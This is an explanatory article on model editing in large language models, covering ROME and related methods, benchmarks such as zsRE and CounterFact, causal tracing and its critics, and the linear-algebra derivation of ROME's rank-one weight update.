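# Model editing in large language models: how locate-and-edit methods work, and their use beyond correcting facts

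## What is model editing, and what was it designed to do?

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's response to chosen inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. For example, an edit can make a model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The edit changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, without retraining the model or adding anything to the prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to illustrate ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method on which much later work builds. On GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, a ROME edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card and alters a single matrix in one of the model's 48 layers.

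Getting the model to answer "Paris" for that one sentence is the easy part. The edit should also carry over to other wordings, so that the model gives the same answer when asked which city to visit to see the Space Needle. It should leave other facts unchanged, such as the locations of Seattle's other landmarks.

### The machinery inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. The vector at each token position serves as a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions; in GPT-style models, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The MLP layer, the part where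 ROME makes its change, processes one position at a time. Leaving out some detail, the update at token position $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. The MLP layer computes its output with two weight matrices:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,k$$

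The function $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands a vector of 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the second, $W_{proj}$, reduces it back to 1,600. The second matrix has about ten million weights, roughly 0.7% of the model.

In the editing literature, the vector $k$ that enters the second matrix is called a key, and the vector $m$ that comes out is called its value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. The names reflect the hypothesis that the second matrix works as a lookup table. Under this hypothesis, when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value adds properties of that subject, including its city, to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then carries the city to the end of the prompt, where the model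 converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. ROME changes $W_{proj}$ so that the same key returns a different value. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), it is a commonly held hypothesis that MLP layers store information and attention reads it, but there are exceptions.

Researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. This format works well for capitals, employers and birthplaces, but much less well for a chain of events or an argument.

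### Repair and theory

One motive for model editing was to correct a model's factual errors. Some answers become outdated because the model's weights reflect its training text and don't update when facts change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, gave the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson of being Britain's prime minister. Other answers are wrong from the start. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, edited a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it answered "Windhoek".

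Unlike a database, a language model has no entry that a curator can find and overwrite to correct a fact. Its knowledge is implicit and its answers vary with the phrasing of the question, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) points out, which makes it hard even to catalogue what the model knows. De Cao and colleagues considered retraining on corrected text often unfeasible, because few groups can reproduce the training of a large model. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) still starts from the problem that knowledge stored in weights stays fixed while the world changes.

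Meng and colleagues, by contrast, developed ROME to study where a GPT model stores its facts. They had used causal tracing, which damages a model's input and restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the correct answer. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and editing gave them a way to test that finding. If those weights hold the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, rewriting them should change the fact under many wordings and leave similar subjects alone. Meng and colleagues wrote that ROME's purpose was "to serve as a tool for understanding mechanisms of knowledge storage". It edits one fact at a time, and they did not intend it as a practical method for training models at scale.

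Meng and colleagues' project page lists fixing mistakes as a reason for locating facts, alongside understanding opaque networks, and the same group soon extended the method to thousands of facts. Still, much of the later criticism of ROME judges it as a maintenance tool, a standard the group had not claimed it met. Both Meng's group and De Cao's warned that the same techniques could put false information into a model.

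### Three families of methods, and fine-tuning

Most surveys sort editing methods into three families: external memory, trained hypernetworks and locate-and-edit. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) add a fourth family for methods that store new facts in extra parameters attached to the model. Others treat these methods as a kind of memory.

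External-memory methods store new facts outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. SERAC, described in *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), stores a list of edits and uses a classifier to check whether a question falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a separate model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. IKE is simpler and puts demonstrations of the new fact into the prompt.

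*ManiEdit* (2026) repeats the standard objection that such methods depend on retrieving the right edit and struggle when a user rewords the question, but this is true of only some of them. Ren and colleagues applied a sequence of edits to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GRACE, a memory method that matches questions by the model's internal states, succeeded on 38% of the edited questions and only 3% of the rewordings. SCR, a plain retrieval method, scored 90% on both. AlphaEdit, the best weight-changing method in the test, scored 46% on the edited questions and 35% on the rewordings.

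A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs changes to another network's weights. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, trains one to transform the gradient, which is the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights to make the new answer more likely. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the gradient has $d^2$ entries, and $d$ can be around 10,000, which makes the gradient far too large for a small network to take as input. But at each token position the gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector, $\delta u^\top$. The hypernetwork therefore takes the $2d$ numbers in $\delta$ and $u$, returns altered versions $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and builds the edit from their product. It is trained to make edits that also work on a reworded question, with a penalty for any shift in the answers to unrelated ones. Training takes less than a day on one graphics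 card, even for models with more than ten billion weights.

Locate-and-edit methods, of which ROME is the standard example, skip the training stage. They select the weights thought to be responsible for a response and calculate the change to those weights directly. They do need statistics about the model's typical keys, which a researcher gathers once from ordinary text.

All of these methods are alternatives to fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new material. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives the example of editing in the false claim that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. Fine-tuning would adjust the weights step by step until "Steve Jobs" became the likely answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning does the same but trains far fewer parameters. LoRA, the best-known variant, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the base weights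 intact, so a user can swap the additions in and out, as *CounterMoral* (2026) describes.

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches by the data they need and the weights they change. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper.

| Method | Examples needed to change one fact | Share of original weights changed | Added cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
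| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA (parameter-efficient) | hundreds | 0%, but adds about 1% | small; none once merged into the weights |
| IKE (external memory) | 33 | 0% | a longer prompt for every query |
| MEND (hypernetwork) | 1, after training the hypernetwork | up to 4% | none |
| ROME (locate-and-edit) | 1 | up to 1% | none |

Changing the weights has a clear advantage in speed at run time. Ren and colleagues measured both the time to make an edit and the time to answer a question afterwards, and no method did well on both. A model with edited weights answers as fast as the original, but the edit takes longer to make. A text store takes almost no time to update but slows down the answers. Editing speed also differs among the weight-changing methods. According to Youssef and colleagues, a trained MEND hypernetwork edits ten facts into the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA-7B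 in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT, ROME's successor for many facts, takes almost 170.

The table's example counts for fine-tuning reflect how people usually adapt a model to a task, but editing can be done with far fewer. De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on one fact at a time as a baseline. Fine-tuning every layer of their question-answering model changed the target answer in 100% of cases but preserved only 68% of the other answers. Their own hypernetwork, KnowledgeEditor, changed the target answer in 95% of cases and preserved 99% of the others. Results like these gave fine-tuning a reputation as the field's weak baseline.

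Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning did poorly at model editing because of how researchers ran it. The usual code trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly. Switching to that approach alone raised the success rate of one fine-tuning variant from 75.3% to 99.7% on 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B. Training on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to the model's general ability. Their final method also restricts training to one well-chosen part of the model. With 3,000 facts, it reached 99% success at 0.27 seconds per edit, compared with 64.5% and 12.3 seconds for AlphaEdit.

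So the earlier claim that specialised editors beat fine-tuning does not hold for large sets of facts, at least when judged by whether the model retains the new answer. The comparison includes general ability on standard benchmarks, but none of its four measures tests whether closely related facts stayed the same. Fine-tuning also requires the user to train again on the accumulated set whenever a new fact arrives, whereas ROME would need only one more edit.

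### Three measures and two test sets

Efficacy measures whether an edit succeeds on the prompt used to make it, generalisation whether it succeeds on rewordings of that prompt, and specificity whether answers about other subjects stay the same. Other papers call these reliability, generality and locality. The three trade off against each other. An edit that is too weak changes the answer only for the original wording, while one that is too strong changes it for every wording but also changes answers about other subjects, so all three scores are needed to judge an edit.

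Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, built zsRE, the older of the two main test sets, to train systems that extract relations from text by answering crowd-sourced questions. De Cao and colleagues adopted it for editing because it came with human-written paraphrases, and Mitchell and colleagues added an unrelated question to each record. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), a paraphrase of that question, and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The model's answer to the unrelated question should stay the same after the edit.

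zsRE has two weaknesses as a test of editing. Its facts are true, so a model may already lean towards the right answer before anyone edits it. Its specificity check also draws questions at random, and an edit to a Swiss tank is unlikely to disturb an Australian strike. In the tests that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23% and 25% on specificity, and so did the unedited model. The measure could not tell a careful method from a careless one.

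They built CounterFact to fix both problems. It holds 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert, to which the model initially gives a lower probability than the true one. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two rewordings of the prompt test whether the edit generalises. Ten more prompts ask about neighbouring subjects, here other organisations based in Ankara such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose locations the edit must not change. Other prompts invite free text, for instance about what surrounds the university's headquarters, to test whether the model mentions Glasgow without being asked directly where the headquarters are.

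The methods' results differ on this harder test. The table shows the percentage of prompts passed for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 records. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much any single weight can change.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
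| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method compared here inserts the new fact, but only ROME also applies it across different wordings while staying close to the unedited model on similar subjects. For example, after MEND changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model generated text that also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine.

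CounterFact's scoring is lenient, though, because an edit passes on efficacy if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model doesn't produce it. Ren and colleagues used a stricter test on zsRE, in which the edited model wrote out its answer and a second model judged the meaning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, single ROME edits scored 36% on efficacy and 42% on generalisation. These scores were low partly because reasoning models proved harder to edit than general-purpose ones, but even on ordinary chat models, the weight-changing methods fell well short of their published, near-perfect single-edit scores.

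## How do researchers find where a fact is computed?

A locate-and-edit method needs a layer to edit, but nothing in the weights marks which layers contribute to a given fact. Meng and colleagues looked for these layers with causal tracing, which compares a model's normal run on a sentence with damaged and partly repaired runs.

### Three runs of the same sentence

For example, the model should complete the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the sentence as usual, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token position and every layer.

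In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and leaves the other words unchanged. Those words still indicate that the answer should be a place, but the noise removes much of the information about which building is meant, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.

The restoration run starts with the same kind of damage, but the researcher replaces the damaged state at one position and one layer with the state saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation then runs without further intervention. If restoring this state makes "Seattle" likely again, the state carried information that the answer depends on.

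Write $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability after restoring the state at position $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is the harm done by the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of that harm one repaired state undoes:

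$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 50 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of "Space Needle" raises the probability to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Restoring the layer-15 state at the word "in" raises it only to 11%, an indirect effect of 1 point. This suggests that at layer 15, much of the information that supports the answer "Seattle" is at the end of the subject's name. The indirect effects of different states don't add up to the total effect, because restoring a state at layer 15 also repairs the states that later layers compute from it.

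Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the model's token vectors and ran each sentence with ten different noise samples. With noise a third as large, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to trace anything.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

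States with large indirect effects fell into two groups. The first was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. The second, which was a new finding, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. At that token, the model may not yet have processed the words that specify which fact is requested.

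To find out what produces these states, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the best run of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points and the best run of attention layers recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Each figure comes from restoring ten layers, so the two aren't shares of the 8.7 points. The need to restore ten layers was also an early sign that no single layer produces these states alone.

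Individual facts also differ from these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame". When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the subject's last token separately for each sentence, the average recovery rose from 8.7 to about 11 points, so the best layer differs between facts.

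### Severing the MLP path

Restoring a state shows that it carries useful information, but not whether later layers still have to process it. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token as before, but froze the MLP layers' outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could still travel up the residual stream, but it could no longer change what the MLP layers added.

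When the MLP layers were frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, because that effect depended on later MLP layers processing them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, which suggests that the necessary MLP computation was already complete by those layers. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis based on these results. Under this hypothesis, MLP layers in the middle of the network recall a fact at the subject's last token. Several of these layers add to the result before attention carries it to the end of the prompt. The researchers also conjectured that the order of the middle layers does not matter, so any one of them could store any fact.

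ROME tested the tracing result by editing GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had picked out. ROME presents this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

### Edit success does not follow the trace

That match was between the average tracing effect and the average edit success over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to that fact should work better at layers with a large tracing effect than at layers with a small one.

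In one study, researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP layers. For many facts, this effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers spread through the model. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

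The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, and much of it probably came from failures at the last layer. Such uniformly high scores could hide a real link with tracing. But scores on reworded prompts varied much more, and the result was similar, with the layer explaining 27.9% of the variation and tracing adding 2.4 percentage points. The link was also no stronger among the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

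Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, each closer to tracing in some respect. Tracing reversal trains the model to give the answer it gave in the corrupted run. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and fact amplification raises it. Fact forcing keeps the noise on the subject and edits the model to give the true answer anyway, which is nearly what a restoration run does. The table shows the percentage of variation in edit success explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and tracing together. The fine-tuning method changes five adjacent layers.

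| Editing task | ROME: layer alone | ROME: with tracing | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing gave its largest gain, 3.2 points, on fact forcing, the task designed to match tracing most closely. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

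This refutes the idea that an editor can use a fact's trace to choose which layer to change for that fact. ROME still had an average score of 99% at layer 6. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered two models and short English prompts, and they didn't run the same fact-by-fact test on the choice of token.

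The result conflicts less with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer can store any fact. If they are right, edits should work at many layers, but a successful edit at one layer is then poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at other layers. They wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

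In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) worked out a more specific mechanism. Because $W_{proj}$ reduces 6,400 numbers to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, at least 4,800 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output. The keys for two subjects can differ along such a direction without that difference affecting the layer's output.

Let $u$ be one of these directions, so that $W_{proj}u = 0$, and suppose the keys $k_A$ and $k_B$ of two prompts differ along it. Let $w$ be a second direction, at right angles to $u$, that could change the model's answer but has the same value in both prompts, so it normally lies dormant. Now take the combined direction $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$ and replace the part of $k_B$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $k_A$. The layer's output for prompt B becomes

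$$W_{proj}k_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(u^\top k_A - u^\top k_B\big)\,W_{proj}\,w$$

The difference along $u$, which had no effect on the layer's output, now changes the activation along $w$, which had been inactive. The model's answer changes as if someone had found and replaced the stored fact, even though neither direction helped produce the original answer.

Makelov and colleagues show that replacing a key along one direction has approximately the same effect as a rank-one edit like ROME's. Such an edit can therefore create a new route through a layer, whether or not the layer already stored the fact. This explains how edits could succeed at layers where causal tracing finds only small effects, although it doesn't establish that every ROME edit works this way.

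In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether successful edits confirm a location. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, and edited the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. An earlier method had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the place where truthfulness is encoded. With that method's simple edits, the chosen heads did far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The chosen 16 now made the model about as truthful as training across all the heads did, but so did 16 random heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited individually, 5 were as effective.

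The advantage of the chosen heads disappeared once the edits improved, so comparing edits at different locations is not enough by itself to confirm where a model computes something. The layers where ROME works best could also lose their advantage with better edits, though nobody has shown this for facts in MLP layers.

### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), who offer the main defence of localisation, accept much of this criticism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they found that editing the components picked out by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that because tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, it tends to favour components that extract a fact and put it into words over those that look it up. Editing the extraction step may change the answer to one kind of question but leave the original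 fact available for others.

In one study, researchers looked directly for the lookup step, where the model adds a fact to its internal state, using the sports played by 1,567 athletes. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to read the athlete's sport from that state. They assumed that the layers where the classifier's accuracy rose sharply were adding the fact, and fine-tuned only the MLP weights in those layers. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they looked instead for the MLP layers that feed the components that extract the fact. They ran the tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

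Edits to facts about 16 or 64 athletes carried over best to multiple-choice questions when they targeted the lookup layers, with accuracy on the new answer more than 40 points higher than for any other way of choosing weights. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly removed facts came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The classifiers could also still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after tracing-guided edits.

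Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether an edit produces the new answer, which edits to many different layers can do. Location did matter when Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer was still in the model. But their evidence is narrower than the headline figures suggest. When they edited every athlete in one sport, most choices of weights did about equally well, and the methods differed on the retraining test only for the selected athletes. They also used fine-tuning, so the results don't show that ROME would gain as much from a better choice of layer.

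### Tests on newer models

The broad pattern from GPT-2 XL also appears in several later models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a fast approximation of tracing, and found the same two sites in all the language models it tested. However, the early site involved both MLP and attention layers.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. In the GPT models and most of the Llama models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, sometimes larger than restoring the MLP layers.

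The severing test gave a different result in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where severing the most influential attention layers reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layers reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer. When they completely blocked the outputs of five successive attention layers, far fewer words related to the subject could be read from the model's internal state at the subject's last token. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers and that editing methods should target those layers.

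Another possible reading is that blocking attention stops the MLP layers from looking up a fact because they never receive the full name. Earlier work reviewed in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that early attention gathers the tokens of a name into its last position. If this reading is right, attention is necessary for recall but doesn't store the fact.

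Experiments by Hochman and colleagues make it harder to assign a fact to any one place. Using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a minimal set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can give the right answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they passed Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

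The processing finished early, at layer 5 on average in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, but most facts needed several layers. In a third of the Llama cases and almost four fifths of the Qwen cases, the minimal set skipped at least one layer between its first and last. The search also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same processing for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models normally use this second set for that processing, or only when an experimenter blocks the first.

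On this account, an edit works if it changes a step that the computation has to pass through, even if the fact isn't stored there. Hochman and colleagues call the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". But their results support Meng and colleagues' finding that the important computation happens fairly early, at the subject's tokens.

A trace's result can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for tracing and editing, reports that the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location moved between layers 12, 16 and 20 across three phrasings. These are only three examples, and one of the prompts, "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", has many natural endings besides "Paris". For general rules, the form of the knowledge also matters. In Qwen and Llama models, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level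 Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule to earlier layers than specific instances of it.

### Choosing a layer in practice

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers, but usually once per model rather than for each fact. *Moir* (2026), for instance, averages traces over many facts and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect peaks at layer 4. Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact result doesn't rule out this approach, since they recommend editing an early-to-middle layer, in much the same region that the average trace identifies.

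Whether the average trace finds the best layers to edit depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success across the layers of models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen.

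*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers mild support for tracing. In Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, editing the layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0% on a detailed test of generalisation, compared with 70.9% for editing the last three layers. But it scored slightly lower on the matching test of specificity, and the last three layers are a weak baseline.

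A more direct approach is to try every layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the best layer for each individual fact with the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer reached at least 98.7% efficacy in all three models, against 100% for the fact-by-fact choice. A harder dataset of biographical text, WikiBio, showed larger differences:

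| Efficacy on WikiBio (%) | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Best single layer for the dataset | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9 | 68.2 |

So editing one fixed layer gives most of the available benefit, but the average trace can point to the wrong layer. Datta and colleagues chose the single layer in this comparison using the test facts themselves, which gave it an advantage, though layers chosen using separate facts also worked well on the test facts. To avoid running trial edits, they estimate the best layer from gradients computed for both the old answer and the new one. The standard trace uses only the old answer, so it contains no information about the new one.

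## How does an edit rewrite a layer's weights?

Once a researcher has chosen a layer, ROME has to change $W_{proj}$ there so that the key for "Space Needle" returns a value that leads to "Paris". Every token of every text passes through the same matrix, so a careless change would affect much more than what the model outputs about the Space Needle. ROME limits these side effects by treating the matrix as a store of many key-value pairs and finding the least disruptive way to add one more.

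### A matrix as a memory

A matrix can hold pairs of vectors because of a simple property of multiplication. Take a key $k_1$ of length one and a value $v_1$. The product $v_1k_1^\top$ is a matrix, and multiplying it by $k_1$ gives back $v_1$, because $k_1^\top k_1 = 1$. Multiplying it by a key at right angles to $k_1$ gives zero. A sum of such products can therefore store several pairs:

$$W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top + v_3k_3^\top + \dots$$

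If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, $W$ returns exactly the right value for each. Kohonen and Anderson separately described such linear associative memories in 1972.

The keys in a language model overlap, so a lookup returns the right value mixed with fragments of others. The best $W$ therefore minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs. Because of the overlap, the matrix usually already returns something for a new key $k$, and adding $vk^\top$ adds the new value to that output instead of replacing it. The delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes as an improvement on plain addition, writes only the difference between the wanted value and the current one. ROME does the same, and also limits how much the edit changes the values returned for other keys.

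An older account of MLP layers as memories gives each neuron its own key and value. As *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises it, the key is the set of weights that determine when the neuron becomes active, and the value is the vector it adds to the output. Each layer of GPT-2 XL therefore has 6,400 of these pairs. ROME instead uses the whole pattern of 6,400 activations as the key, so a fact need not belong to any particular neuron.

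The two accounts lead to different ways of editing. The Knowledge Neurons method, based on the older account, selects about ten neurons linked to a fact and changes their outgoing weights. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, it produced the new answer for only 28.7% of CounterFact's edits, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. They used default settings, so a better-tuned version might have succeeded more often.

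Recent theory offers some support for the memory view. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an MLP layer is exactly equivalent to a sum of stored pairs, after a correction for how its keys overlap. The correction uses the inverse of the keys' covariance, which also appears in ROME's formula. But the proof is short algebra that applies to any weights, even random ones, provided the example keys cover every direction. It shows that an MLP layer can always be described as a memory, but not that training fills it with separate facts.

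They also built a small model in which the description is literally true. They trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that stored facts about books and their authors, then replaced that MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were changed. Without further training, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combined how well it gave the new answers, handled rewordings and kept the unchanged facts. Pretrained language models have many layers and no MLP built in advance to store facts, and the analysis doesn't yet extend to them.

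### The least disruptive update

Write $W$ for the original matrix, $W'$ for the edited one, and $K$ for a matrix whose columns are the keys that should keep their old values. ROME solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

The edit must store the new pair exactly while changing the old outputs as little as possible. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) formulates the problem this way. Meng and colleagues derived the same update from the assumption that $W$ already fits its stored pairs as well as any matrix could.

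To solve it, let $\Delta = W' - W$ be the change and let $C = KK^\top$. The quantity to minimise is then $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The condition becomes $\Delta k = v - Wk$, the gap between the value the edit needs and the one the layer currently returns. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $L$, combines the two into one expression:

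$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) - L^\top\big(\Delta k - (v - Wk)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero, which gives $\Delta C = Lk^\top$. Multiplying both sides on the right by $C^{-1}$, and using the fact that $C$ is symmetric, gives the update:

$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Putting this back into the condition gives $L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top k = v - Wk$. The product $(C^{-1}k)^\top k$ is a single number, so dividing by it gives

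$$L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

This is a rank-one update, the product of one column and one row. In GPT-2 XL, the column $L$ has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400, so 8,000 numbers determine a change to about ten million weights. The column fixes the direction in which the layer's output moves, and the row fixes how far it moves for each key. For any other key $q$, the formula gives

$$W'q = Wq + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}q}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

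The fraction is the share of the correction that $q$ receives. It equals 1 when $q$ is the edited key $k$, and 0 when $q$ is at right angles to $k$ after weighting by $C^{-1}$. When it falls between 0 and 1, the edit partly changes the layer's output for $q$ as a side effect.

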